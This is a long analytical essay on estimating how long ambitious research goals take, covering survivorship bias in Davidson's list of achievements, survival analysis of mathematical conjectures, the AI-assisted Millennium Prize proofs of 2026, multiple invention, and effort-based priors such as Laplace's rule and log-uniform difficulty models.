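The same bias is stronger in a list that Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, used to estimate how long it might take to build an AI that can do virtually any mental work a person can. He wanted to know how ambitious research efforts usually turn out, and gives 11 examples with a median completion time of 75 years. His supporting document, *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, sets out the achievements in ten entries and puts the mean at 78 years. These are eight of them:

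| Starting point | End point | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1930: physicists don't know of the strong nuclear force | 1945: atom bomb | 15 |
| 1927: biologists don't know that DNA carries genes | 1957: they understand how DNA, RNA and proteins are related | 30 |
| 1900: doctors treat infections mostly with folk remedies | 1962: most of today's classes of antibiotics are on the market | 62 |
| 1900: no controlled powered flight | 1969: Moon landing and jumbo jet | 69 |
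| 1895: physicists don't know of the electron | 1970: complete theory of the known particles and forces except gravity | 75 |
| 1789: a first modern list of chemical elements | 1871: Mendeleev's periodic table | 82 |
| 1881: first solar panel | 2017: solar supplies 2.6% of the world's electricity | 136 |
| 1712: first commercial steam engine | 1860: steam supplies 80% of US power | 148 |

Most of these achievements were not goals that anyone had set at the starting date. Nobody in 1712 was trying to supply four-fifths of American power with steam. Davidson picked the end points afterwards, and different ones would change the median. For flight, he counts from 1900, which leaves out the century of failure before it. Counting from Cayley's sketch in 1799 to the Wrights' first powered flight gives 104 years.

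Davidson's list includes only successes, so it leaves out fusion power and a cure for cancer. Half of the goals on it were reached within 75 years. If there were 11 similar goals that researchers never reached, the chance of success within 75 years would fall from a half to a quarter. With 22 such failures, it would be a sixth.

Davidson acknowledges the problem and, in his more cautious estimate, divides the yearly chance of success by three to allow for it. That would be about right if there had been two failures for every success, but nobody has counted the failures. Counting them would be difficult, because researchers tend to drop a failing goal quietly or change it into something they can achieve.

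### How long conjectures stay open

Mathematicians keep better records. A conjecture is a precise statement that someone believes but can't prove, and mathematicians keep listing the famous ones until someone proves or disproves them.

Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes how AI Impacts studied the time conjectures take to be settled. In 2014 the researchers collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, with the dates they were proposed and settled, and in 2020 they checked which of the open ones had since been settled. They analyzed the waiting times with the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to study how long patients survive when some are still alive at the end of a trial. Averaging the waiting times of only the settled conjectures would have repeated Davidson's mistake.

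The method goes through the ages one at a time. For each age, n is the number of conjectures that were still open when they reached it, and d is the number that mathematicians settled at that age. Multiplying the results together gives the share still open:

share still open = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × (1 − d₃/n₃) × …

A conjecture proposed in 1990 and still unsettled counts in n at each age it has already reached and is left out at later ages. This uses the fact that the conjecture has lasted this long, without anyone having to guess when it will be settled.

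The resulting curve is close to an exponential with a half-life of 117 years, so about half the conjectures remain open after 117 years and a quarter after 234. On an exponential curve, the chance that a problem is solved in the next year doesn't depend on its age. Here that chance is about 0.6%.

On this curve, 48% of conjectures are still open after 124 years, the time it took to prove the four-colour theorem. That wait was about average for a notable conjecture, although the theorem was considered famously hard to prove.

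Bergal lists several ways the sample could mislead. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone eventually solved it, which would make the waits look too short. Conjectures may also become notable because they are hard, which would make the waits look too long. And very few conjectures are old enough to provide data for the far end of the curve.

Hisano and Sornette (2012) raise a more basic objection in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*. They dated 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, of which 60 had been settled by January 2012 and 84 were still open. The number of new conjectures had been growing by about 2% a year, enough to triple every 55 years. World population, which they used as a stand-in for the number of mathematicians, grew at a similar rate.

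This growth affects which waiting times we can observe. With growth of 2% a year, mathematicians a century ago proposed only about 14% as many conjectures as they do now, and two centuries ago about 2%. Only a conjecture at least 200 years old can have waited 200 years for a solution, and hardly any are that old. Long waits would therefore be rare among solved problems even if most problems took a thousand years to solve. The growth alone makes the number of solved problems fall roughly exponentially as waiting time increases, which hides the true pattern of how long problems take.

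Hisano and Sornette also found too few conjectures with waits of between a few years and a few decades, probably because a problem that falls quickly rarely becomes famous. They tried four differently shaped curves for the underlying waiting time but couldn't tell from the data which was right. They couldn't reject the simplest one, a constant chance of 1% a year, but concluded that they had too little data to say anything meaningful.

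Their objection is less damaging to AI Impacts' curve than to a plain list of waiting times, because the Kaplan–Meier method compares each conjecture only with others that reached the same age. The method still assumes that a 50-year-old conjecture was as likely to be solved in 1850 as in 2000, when far more mathematicians were at work. But there were also far more conjectures to work on in 2000. If both numbers grew at about the same rate, each conjecture may have received a fairly steady amount of attention, which would help explain why a constant yearly rate fits at all.

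### Forecasts that have come due

The conjecture counts have produced two public forecasts that we can compare with events. In December 2010, Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland wrote in New Scientist that there was about a 50% chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024. This is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check. They based the forecast on how long 18 other famous problems had taken to solve.

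Critics soon pointed out that mathematicians had solved all 18 problems. Hisano and Sornette redid the estimate with their own figures and got 41%.

The year 2024 passed without a solution, and The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still described the question as unsolved on 28 November 2026. A single miss is weak evidence against a forecast of 50%. A forecast of 10% would have been closer, but it gave a miss a 90% chance, which is less than twice the 50% chance given by the original forecast.

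A better reason for doubting both forecasts lies in the arithmetic. Stephen Cook stated the problem precisely in 1971. At 1% a year, a conjecture from 1971 has a 41% chance of falling at some time in its first 53 years, that is, by 2024:

1 − e^(−0.01 × 53) = 0.41

This matches Hisano and Sornette's figure exactly, but by 2012 P versus NP had already gone unsolved for 41 of those years. At the same rate, the chance of a solution in the remaining twelve was about 11%. Growth in the number of mathematicians would have raised that chance a little. A forecaster who counts years that have already passed as if they were still to come will be too optimistic about any old problem.

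Sempere set up a test of a different rule, Laplace's rule, which dates from the eighteenth century. Under this rule, the chance of solving a problem in the next year falls as the problem ages, and after n years of failure it is 1/(n + 2). That is 1 in 52 for a problem that has been open for 50 years, and 1 in 170 for one that has been open for 168 years, which is the same as AI Impacts' constant rate.

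*Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* (2019), a post on the computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog, describes how a similar rule conflicts with a constant rate. If someone comes across a conjecture at a random point in its life, there is a 75% chance that it will stay open for at least a third as long again. A 200-year-old conjecture would therefore have a 75% chance of staying open for another 67 years. With a constant 1% chance of being resolved each year, that probability would be only 51%. The two approaches agree for a conjecture about 87 years old and grow further apart for older ones.

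Sempere's *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs*, published on Measure is unceasing, lists 206 conjectures that were open in November 2022. Laplace's rule gives a 90% chance that mathematicians will settle 6 to 16 of them in three years, 11 to 24 in five and 23 to 40 in ten. At AI Impacts' rate of 1 in 170 a year, they would settle fewer than 4 in three years and about 6 in five, so a careful count could show which prediction is more accurate.

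The first three years of the forecast ended in November 2025, but Sempere hasn't published a count alongside it. The five-year check, due in late 2027, will include 2026, when AI began to settle old conjectures in large numbers, so the result may reflect AI's progress more than the accuracy of Laplace's rule.

### Two Millennium problems in eleven weeks

The events of 2026 severely test the assumption that hard problems are solved at a constant yearly rate. The cleanest test uses a list fixed in advance, and the best known is the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. If each problem had a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year, we would expect one of the seven to have been solved by now, but mathematicians and their machines have solved three.

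The first Millennium Prize problem to be solved was the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved without AI. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved another, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million.

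On 20 November the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The hypothesis is that all the important zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers lie on a single line. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that Alpöge published the proof as code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls it "a moment of enormous historic significance".

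The age of the Riemann hypothesis is not evidence against a constant rate of solutions. It lasted 167 years after Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859, and on AI Impacts' curve, 37% of conjectures last at least that long. We expected one solution and got three, which is a little surprising, but a constant rate would produce at least three about 6% of the time.

The timing is much harder to explain. Six problems remained after Perelman's proof. If each independently had a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year, the chance that two would be solved in a given three-month period was about 1 in 30,000. It would be unfair to choose the period after seeing the results, but the chance of two being solved within three months of each other at any time since Perelman's proof is still well under 1%.

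So the problems can't have been falling independently at a constant rate. Something raised the chances for several of them at once, and the obvious candidate is the AI that solved both. The rate may well have been steady for most of the two centuries before that, so AI Impacts' curve, which stops in 2020, could describe that period correctly and still be a bad guide to the next year.

Hard goals might still be reached at a constant rate per unit of effort, even though they aren't reached at a constant rate per year. The Navier–Stokes agents worked for a total of 880,000 hours. If an hour of an agent's work were equal to an hour of a mathematician's, the agents would have done about 440 years of full-time work in less than four days. The problem might then have needed as much effort as anyone expected.

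Most of the year's other results don't fit that explanation. In October, OpenAI released 722 papers on a wide range of math problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. Unless that much computing is equivalent to many years of human work, the effort each problem needed must have fallen.

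### How many attempts failed?

A list of AI successes has the same weakness as Davidson's list of achievements, unless someone also reports the failures. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026, announced what the company called a selection of results, on ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. At a yearly rate of 1 in 170, people would solve ten problems a year from a pool of 1,700 without AI. Mathematics may well have that many, so the ten results alone couldn't show that anything had changed.

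An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* compared the announcement to a lottery win. OpenAI had given the computing cost as about $2,000. The expert said that someone who wins €20,000 with a €20 ticket has done very well, but less well if they bought €5,000 worth of tickets. Failed attempts affect how much each proof cost and what to expect from the next attempt, though not whether the proofs are correct.

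The October release was more informative because it came with the number of problems attempted. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. If each group stands for one problem, the model succeeded on about 9%. The true rate could be somewhat higher or lower, because the results in one group may settle several problems or only part of one.

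If mathematicians solved 1 in 170 open problems a year, they would solve about 24 of 4,000 annually and would need about sixteen years to solve 372. This comparison probably overstates the model's progress, because AI Impacts' rate comes from famous conjectures, and many of the 4,000 problems may have stayed open only because few people had tried them. Even at 5% a year, though, solving 372 would take nearly two years.

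A failure rate of around 90% also matters less when each attempt takes little effort. A mathematician who spends ten years on the wrong problem loses much of a career, so mathematicians have good reason to avoid the hardest problems. A company can give the same model thousands of problems and publish whichever solutions work.

One model's failure to solve a problem is weak evidence about what the next model will do. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying in August that the company had tried other major problems "without success" and had not yet solved a Millennium problem. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution the following month.

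## Does success come from accumulated effort or from a new idea or tool?

Sudden successes can come from accumulated effort or from a new idea or tool, and we can't tell which by counting them. Mathematicians may have needed all 124 years of work on the four-colour theorem, or only a fast computer and a few years to learn how to use it, and the wait would have been equally long in both cases.

### Five accounts of success

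The simplest account is that success comes from steady effort. Each hour of work brings the goal a little closer, as in digging a tunnel, and more workers would reach it sooner.

Another explanation for sudden success is that something the goal depends on improves unnoticed until it is good enough. Engines became lighter for decades before the first powered airplane flew, and someone who watched only the attempts at flight would have thought nothing was happening.

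Sometimes a field has the materials and money it needs but lacks one idea about how to use them.

A problem may instead be tool-gated, meaning that researchers are waiting for a tool from outside their field. The tool can resemble a hidden input, but people in other fields develop it for their own reasons, and it may arrive without warning.

The last explanation is that the goal is a collection of smaller problems, each with its own threshold. Researchers solve them one at a time, so the number solved rises smoothly.

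Three questions help to tell these accounts apart. Were rivals close behind the winner? Would more effort earlier have brought success earlier? Did the date follow the field's own effort or an input from outside? The answers we would expect are roughly these:

| If success comes from | Rivals | More effort earlier | The date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady effort | Close behind, if they worked as hard | Brings success forward | Follows the field's own effort |
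| A hidden input | Several, once the input is good enough | Helps if people spend it on the input | Follows the input |
| One missing idea | None for years, unless they hear of it | Helps only by adding people who might think of it | Follows nothing closely |
| A tool from outside | Several, soon after the tool arrives | Mostly wasted | Follows the tool |
| Many thresholds | Vary from problem to problem | Brings some successes forward | No single date |

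Close rivals are consistent with almost every explanation considered here except a missing idea. Asking whether earlier effort would have succeeded distinguishes the explanations better, but the evidence is always indirect because the question concerns something that never happened.

### How many jumps can make a smooth line

Cotton-Barratt's difficulty threshold, described earlier, applies to a single problem. In a companion essay on whole fields of research, Cotton-Barratt argues that a field's total benefit tends to grow with the logarithm of the total effort, so each doubling of effort adds roughly the same benefit.

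Suppose a field has ten problems that take about 1 unit of work each, ten that take 10 units and ten that take 100. Researchers who start with the easiest spend 10 units on the first batch, 100 on the second and 1,000 on the third. Each batch takes ten times as much work as the one before, but yields about the same benefit if hard problems are worth no more on average than easy ones.

Real researchers don't know which problems are easy. Cotton-Barratt therefore also tried the opposite extreme, in which researchers know nothing about difficulty and work equally on all the problems at once. He took 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last. The first 200 units of work solved 16 of them, the next 800 solved 42 more, and another 1,000 solved only 23.

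This is slightly better than the logarithmic rule. Under that rule, doubling from 1,000 units to 2,000 should halve the benefit of one extra unit, but in his model the benefit fell by a factor of only about 1.4. He suspects the model is unrealistic here, because as its problems run out, everyone crowds onto the ones that remain, whereas real fields usually find new questions as they grow.

In most fields effort has also been growing. If the total work done in a field doubles every fifteen years and returns are logarithmic, the field makes the same gain every fifteen years, and a graph of progress against time is a straight line. Progress would look steady on that graph even though each gain took twice as much work as the last, and every individual success could have been sudden.

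Cancer shows a somewhat similar pattern. The overall death rate has fallen at a nearly constant pace while the number of clinical trials has multiplied and a few cancers have become treatable in a matter of years. But much of the decline came from people quitting smoking, so the comparison is loose.

The rule works badly near the beginning or end of a field, and it fails if one discovery is worth far more than the next best. Cotton-Barratt suggests that in that case it may be better to treat the field as a single problem of unknown difficulty. Fusion power is probably like this, since it is useful only when every stage works.

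### How often do two people get there at once?

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any one inventor.

In 1961, the American sociologist Robert Merton proposed a bolder hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", meaning discoveries that more than one person makes, according to the University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science*. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death, and other people made them again.

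In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, Lemley (2011) applies the same idea to patents. He examines the steam engine, the telegraph, the telephone, the light bulb and a dozen other inventions, and finds rivals or close predecessors for nearly all of them. One of his explanations is a sudden change in supply. If batteries become much cheaper and last longer, many inventors will start making portable versions of plug-in devices at about the same time.

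Robert Noyce and Jack Kilby invented the integrated circuit, an electrical circuit on a single piece of silicon, within months of each other. New materials had become available, and Noyce was sure that someone else would soon have invented it if his own company hadn't.

Lemley writes that almost all significant technologies have simultaneous inventors. But Ogburn and Thomas set out to collect simultaneous inventions, so their list doesn't show what share of all inventions are simultaneous. Likewise, AI Impacts set out to find jumps, so its survey doesn't show how common jumps are.

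For *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter took about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970 from an ordinary Wikipedia timeline and looked for other people who had worked on them independently. In 105 cases (55%), someone else had at least described a workable mechanism or seriously tried to build one. In 72 cases (38%), someone else had succeeded or nearly succeeded. The share hardly varied between electrical, chemical, mechanical and medical inventions. Multiple invention is therefore very common among famous inventions, but it is an exaggeration to say that it happens with almost all of them.

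Independent discoveries are much rarer in everyday research. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* describes a 1966 survey that asked nearly 2,000 academics how worried they were that someone would publish their current result first, and 1.2% said someone already had. If respondents were typically halfway through their projects, the chance of being beaten to publication over a whole project was about 2.5%.

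A later study used the Protein Data Bank, the archive AlphaFold depended on. Laboratories usually deposit a structure there confidentially before they publish it, so the archive records which teams were unknowingly racing each other. Such races occurred for 2.9% of proteins.

The gap between 3% and 38% probably exists because biologists can often tell in advance which proteins will matter, and they concentrate on those. In the same data, the most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group.

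Clancy also calculates how likely a discovery would be to remain unmade if its discoverer had given up. If the chance that someone else makes it is 2% to 3% each year, the chance that nobody has made it after twenty years is between 54% and 67%. At 10% a year, it is only 12%. The higher rate is the better guide to the famous goals in this report because many people were working on them, at least where somebody had the means to reach the goal.

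### What close rivals can't prove

Multiples, discoveries that two or more people make independently, can be common even when discovery isn't inevitable. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined a thousand blindfolded men who each reach for one of a thousand apples on a tree. On average, 368 apples get one hand and 264 get two or more, so 42% of the apples that anyone picks are multiples. The 368 apples that nobody touches stand for discoveries that nobody makes.

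That is close to Potter's 38%, though the match is probably luck. Histories of invention list only the inventions that someone made, so a list much like Potter's could exist even if more than a third of the inventions that were ready to be made never were.

Merton himself came to a more careful view. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he points out that we usually know who made a discovery but not how many others tried and failed. Nobody knows how many scientists are needed, or how good they must be, to make success likely within a given time. He warns that if a funder cuts the number to avoid duplicated work, the discovery "may become anything but inevitable".

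He also tried to account for genius. He thought others would eventually have made a great scientist's discoveries, but it would have taken many lesser scientists to make them all. On this view, someone like Wilbur Wright changes when a success happens, perhaps by years, but not whether it happens.

Rivals may also reach a goal at about the same time because they have learned the same things. Measure for Measure's *Multiple discoveries and the nature of scientific knowledge* (2024) argues that scientists who share background knowledge tend to explore the same possibilities, and may all miss others that would have worked equally well.

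Wars provide a rough test of this because they keep scientists apart. Clancy describes how, after 1914, papers from opposing sides in the First World War grew less alike every year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians developed different specialities. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When contact resumed, he learned that Soviet researchers had done a great deal of work on such problems. So an idea available in one country can remain unknown in another for decades.

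Another objection is that the rivals in these lists often invented different things. IPBiz's *Do simultanous inventors benefit society equally?* (2016), a post on a patent blog, accuses Lemley of treating simultaneous inventors as interchangeable when they weren't. Potter's list does include loose matches. He counts the steam turbine as a multiple because Carl Gustaf de Laval built one two years before Charles Parsons, although de Laval's was a different type. Even scientific papers that report the same discovery vary in how alike they are, according to an INSEAD Knowledge article by the inventor of a method for finding such pairs.

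How much the differences between solutions matter depends on the goal. A patent examiner has to care about the difference between two turbines. But if the goal is controlled flight, any machine that achieves it counts, however little it resembles the Wright brothers' aircraft. Likewise, a second proof of the four-colour theorem counts however much it differs from the first.

Counting near-successes is a bigger problem, because when a goal has a pass mark, it overstates how soon someone else would have succeeded. The runner-up in the 2020 protein contest might count as a near-success on a loose standard, but its predictions were far less accurate than laboratory measurements.

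### Tools against concepts

Price also thought historians gave too much credit to theories and too little to instruments. In his view, Galileo changed astronomy mainly because he had a telescope and could see things nobody had seen before. In the 1990s the physicist Freeman Dyson counted about twenty scientific revolutions in five hundred years that began with new tools, and only six or seven that began with new concepts. More recently, Alexander Krauss compiled data on more than 750 major discoveries, including the ones that won Nobel Prizes, and traced them to new methods and instruments.

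All three disagreed with a picture many people take from Thomas Kuhn's work of the 1960s. Kuhn described scientists as working within a paradigm, a shared set of assumptions and model problems. Results that don't fit pile up until someone proposes new concepts, and a new paradigm replaces the old one. In this picture, an instrument may produce those results, but the revolution happens when people think about them differently.

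Nearly every modern discovery involves some instrument, so counting the discoveries that used one can't show that the instrument was the missing part. It is more useful to ask how long the instrument had been available before the discovery. A long delay suggests that people lacked an idea, or a reason to look.

The photocopier is the best example of a long delay between early experiments and an invention. Chester Carlson, a patent attorney, thought of using static electricity to hold ink powder in the shape of the original page. According to Lemley, scattered experiments on the effects Carlson needed went back more than 150 years. Large companies were working on photographic copying instead, and nobody else came up with anything similar for decades. Lemley treats the photocopier as almost the only major invention that one person made deliberately and alone. Most of the other inventions he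 credits to one person, such as penicillin and vulcanised rubber, were accidents.

The transistor had the opposite history. The physicist Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for something similar in 1926, but Potter thinks a working one was almost certainly impossible with the materials of the time. Bell Labs filed its own patent in 1948, and for most of the 22 years in between, the idea had no practical use.

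By this test, proving the four-colour theorem required a new tool, since Appel and Haken finished within a few years of computers becoming fast enough. AlphaFold 2 also used a new tool, a kind of neural network that was only three years old. The wind tunnel, however, had been invented thirty years before the Wrights used one, and their contribution was to suspect that everyone's lift tables were wrong.

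Lemley follows historians who say that the Wrights used existing technology for everything except their way of controlling a turn. That account leaves out the Wrights' new tables and the propellers they designed from them.

Tools and concepts are also hard to separate. Measure for Measure summarises the philosopher Ian Hacking's view that laboratory scientists adjust theories and instruments to each other over many years. They design an instrument using a theory of how it works, then judge the theory by what the instrument measures. AlphaFold's attention network is both an idea and a tool, because researchers in another field thought of it and DeepMind could then use it.

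For estimating when a goal will be reached, it matters less whether the missing thing was a concept or an instrument than whether people in the field could have produced it by trying harder. Often they couldn't. Seventeenth-century sailors urgently needed a way to find their longitude at sea, and astronomers hoped to work it out from the position of the moon. According to the University of Turku, Newton's theory of the moon's motion depended on his new mechanics and was still limited by inaccurate measurements of the sky. More demand from sailors would have made little difference until both the mechanics and the measurements had improved.

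### The five goals compared

| Goal | Were rivals close behind? | Would more effort earlier have helped? | What did the date follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | Within a few years, with stronger engines and some knowledge of the Wrights' gliders | Partly: wing tests and glider practice could have started sooner, but engines were too heavy | Both: engines improved for other uses, and the Wrights solved control themselves |
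| Four-colour theorem | Yes, several groups within about a year | Very little, because people couldn't do the checking by hand | Mostly computers, though better ideas cut the computing needed |
| Protein structure prediction | No, and later groups copied AlphaFold, so nobody knows when they would have caught up | Yes for measuring structures and reading sequences, little for prediction alone | Mostly outside data and computing, with DeepMind's design bringing it forward |
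| Fusion power | Nobody has succeeded, and only one facility has passed breakeven | Probably somewhat, since governments paid for less than the planners asked | Undecided: large machines set the pace so far, and new magnets may set it next |
| Conquest of cancer | No single race to win | Yes for smoking and screening, but not for drugs whose targets nobody knew | Many things, including habits, scanners and basic biology |

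None of the goals fits one account perfectly. Flight combined a hidden input with new ideas about control. The four-colour theorem is the clearest case of a goal reached with an outside tool, and cancer is the clearest case of a goal with many thresholds. Protein prediction seems to have combined a hidden input that had nearly reached its threshold with a design far better than its competitors.

Fusion power is the closest example here of accumulated effort, because researchers made most of their progress by building larger machines. But it is also the one goal here that nobody has met, and it could become an example of a new tool instead if SPARC's magnets work as its designers expect.

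Hindsight affects the whole table, because the missing part is easy to name once someone has supplied it. In 1900 many engineers would have said that flight lacked a strong enough engine, but Langley's aircraft later crashed despite having a superb one.

### Can effort elsewhere rescue the estimate?

Someone who believes in effort can reasonably reply that tools also take effort to build. Engineers spent enormous effort on the computers that Appel and Haken used, and biologists spent decades measuring the protein structures that AlphaFold learned from. On this view, difficulty still depends on effort, and it was a mistake to count only the effort inside the field.

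The reply is true, and it sometimes makes the estimate usable, but only if the forecaster knows in advance which outside work matters and can measure it. Heesch and Dürre met both conditions in the 1960s. They estimated that their plan for proving the four-colour theorem might take 50,000 hours on the computer in Hanover. A machine ten times as fast would have needed 5,000 hours, or about seven months of continuous running. Anyone who knew how quickly computers were improving could have turned that into a rough date.

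Their estimate was crude, but computer-hours were still a far better measure of the remaining work than years of failed proofs.

A funder can also fix the estimate if the missing input can be bought. RNA structure prediction, for example, seems to lack measured structures. A funder could pay laboratories to measure more and then count structures instead of prediction groups. The funder would still not know how many structures are enough, but would be counting something that limits progress.

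In other cases nobody can count the relevant work until afterwards. The American fusion planners of 1976 could not have included the work that led to high-temperature superconductors, because physicists hadn't yet discovered those materials and the eventual discoverers weren't trying to build a reactor. To be sure of including it, the planners would have had to count all of physics and materials science. That total grows whether or not fusion advances, so it would have been almost useless for predicting when fusion would arrive.

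There is also no obvious way to decide how much of the work behind a shared tool counts toward a single result. It would be absurd to count all the work of developing computers toward the proof of the four-colour theorem, since people used them for thousands of other things, but counting only the 1,200 hours of computer time that Appel and Haken's tests took makes the proof look almost effortless. The two totals differ by many factors of ten.

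Counting more inputs can even make a forecast worse. On the rough figures given earlier, DeepMind's staff costs added less than 1% to what the structures in the archive had cost. A forecaster who assumed that the chance of success depends on how much new work adds to the total would have given AlphaFold 2 almost no chance. The forecaster would have counted the right inputs but been badly misled, because success depended on someone finally using them.

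The claim that success comes from accumulated effort becomes empty if people apply it after every success. Whenever someone reaches a goal, a historian can find enough earlier work to explain it, and if the goal is still unmet, they can say it needs more work. No outcome could count against such a claim, so it can't help anyone judge whether the chance of success next year is 1% or 20%.

The AI models that proved so many conjectures in 2026 came from companies building general-purpose products, so much of the effort behind the proofs came from outside mathematics. A forecaster in 2015 who counted every hour mathematicians had spent on the Riemann hypothesis would have left out nearly all the work that determined the date of a proof. Adding the hours engineers were spending on neural networks would have seemed eccentric, and even then the forecaster could not have known how many more were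 needed.

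## What should an estimate based on past effort say about an unsolved goal?

An estimate based on past effort should usually give a small chance of success soon, and that chance should shrink slowly as failures add up. It should also change sharply when a new tool arrives, but most such estimates can't, because they are based only on effort.

### Every doubling gets the same chance

Suppose a problem might take as little as x units of effort or as much as y. Cotton-Barratt's basic model uses a log-uniform prior, which gives every doubling of total effort between these limits the same initial chance of containing the solution. Before anyone starts work, the chance that they succeed by the time they have spent z is

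chance of success by z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which turns equal multiples into equal steps. The formula therefore divides the number of doublings from x to z by the number from x to y. If x is 1 and y is 1,024, there are ten doublings, so each has a 10% chance.

Now suppose researchers have spent z and failed, which rules out any difficulty threshold up to z. The chance of success by the time total effort reaches some higher level z′ becomes

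chance of success by z′ = ln(z′/z) / ln(y/z)

Once researchers have spent more effort than the lower limit x, the smallest amount they thought plausible, the estimate no longer depends on x.

Take a problem with an upper limit of a million researcher-years, on which people have already spent 1,000. The chance that doubling the total solves it is

ln(2) / ln(1,000) = 0.693 / 6.908 = 10%

For a single extra researcher-year, the chance is 1/(z × ln(y/z)), or about 1 in 6,900.

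The upper limit is only a guess, but the estimate isn't very sensitive to it. Raising the limit a hundredfold, from 100,000 to ten million, only halves the chance of reaching the goal in the next doubling of effort, from 15% to 7.5%.

The model is unreliable near its upper limit. At 500,000 researcher-years, one more doubling would reach the limit of one million, so the formula gives a 100% probability of success within that doubling. Researchers who had really put in that much work without success would have more reason to doubt the limit than to expect a solution.

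Someone who can't name an upper limit on a goal's difficulty can instead use a Pareto distribution, which doesn't have one. After z units of failed effort, the next unit succeeds with chance α/z, where α sets how quickly probability falls as difficulty rises. Each doubling of total effort then has a 1 − 2^(−α) chance of success, however much effort has already failed. If α is 1, that chance is 50%, and an α of about 0.15 reproduces the 10% in the example. Cotton-Barratt suggests that people may find it easier to guess an upper limit than a value for α.

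### Cotton-Barratt's exceptions

Cotton-Barratt meant the model for one-off problems, such as finding a proof. By contrast, someone who has proofread a few pages of a book can predict fairly well how long the whole book will take, so they don't need a prior that covers several factors of ten.

Some problems combine an unknown part with a long routine part. If the routine part takes 1,000 units of effort, the total must be at least that much, and may well be only slightly more. A fusion power plant is probably like this, since engineers expect to spend about ten years testing a pilot plant however quickly they solve the physics.

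Other problems have a slow method that people know will work. Suppose it takes 100,000 units of effort, and researchers are looking for a shortcut. They should spread their belief about the effort needed over the values below 100,000, with a large spike at 100,000.

Researchers can also often see that success isn't close. Nobody thinks another $100 will produce a fusion power plant today, but the formula gives it a tiny chance. Cotton-Barratt argues that this matters little to a funder, who wants to know what difference a large amount of extra work would make.

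The goal may also be impossible, which both the log-uniform and Pareto versions rule out. A forecaster who thinks there is a 20% chance that it is impossible should reduce the 10% in the example to 8%. If the effort doubles and still fails, the chance that the goal is impossible rises only to about 22%.

### If the problem is waiting for a tool

Now suppose that the same problem is tool-gated. Each year there is a 2% chance that the missing tool arrives, and once it does, researchers soon solve the problem. The chance of success over ten years is

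1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18%

This doesn't depend on how hard people in the field work in the meantime.

A funder who can't tell whether effort or a tool is the obstacle might start by giving each model a weight of 50%. Suppose ten years pass, total effort doubles from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000, and the problem is still unsolved. Under the effort model, that failure had a 90% chance, and under the tool model it had an 82% chance. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a belief on new evidence, gives the effort model a new weight of

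0.90 / (0.90 + 0.82) = 52%

Ten years of failure have hardly changed how much weight the funder gives each model, because failure was likely under both. Even fifty years of failure, with effort doubling every decade, would raise the weight on the effort model to only 58%.

The two models differ much more on what extra effort can do:

| Total effort over the next ten years | Chance of success, effort model | Chance of success, tool model | Weight on the effort model if the work fails |
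|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by a tenth | 1.4% | 18% | 55% |
| Doubles | 10% | 18% | 52% |
| Grows tenfold | 33% | 18% | 45% |
| Grows a hundredfold | 67% | 18% | 29% |

A funder therefore learns most from an unusually large increase in effort. If a hundredfold increase fails, solving the problem probably requires something besides more effort. Nobody has run this test on fusion power, because the American government never spent what its planners asked for in 1976.

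These models are deliberately extreme. To prove the four-colour theorem, Appel and Haken needed both fast computers and several years of work on better lists of configurations. In a more realistic model, effort would count only once the necessary tool was available.

### Starting from Laplace's rule

Davidson developed a more flexible way to learn from failure in his 2021 forecast of general AI, meaning AI that could do virtually any mental work a person can. He started from Laplace's rule, which gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success after n failures.

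Laplace assumed that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first trial every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. This is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Researchers founded the field of AI at a Dartmouth College conference in 1956, so by 2020 they had gone 64 years without success. If each year counts as one trial, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036.

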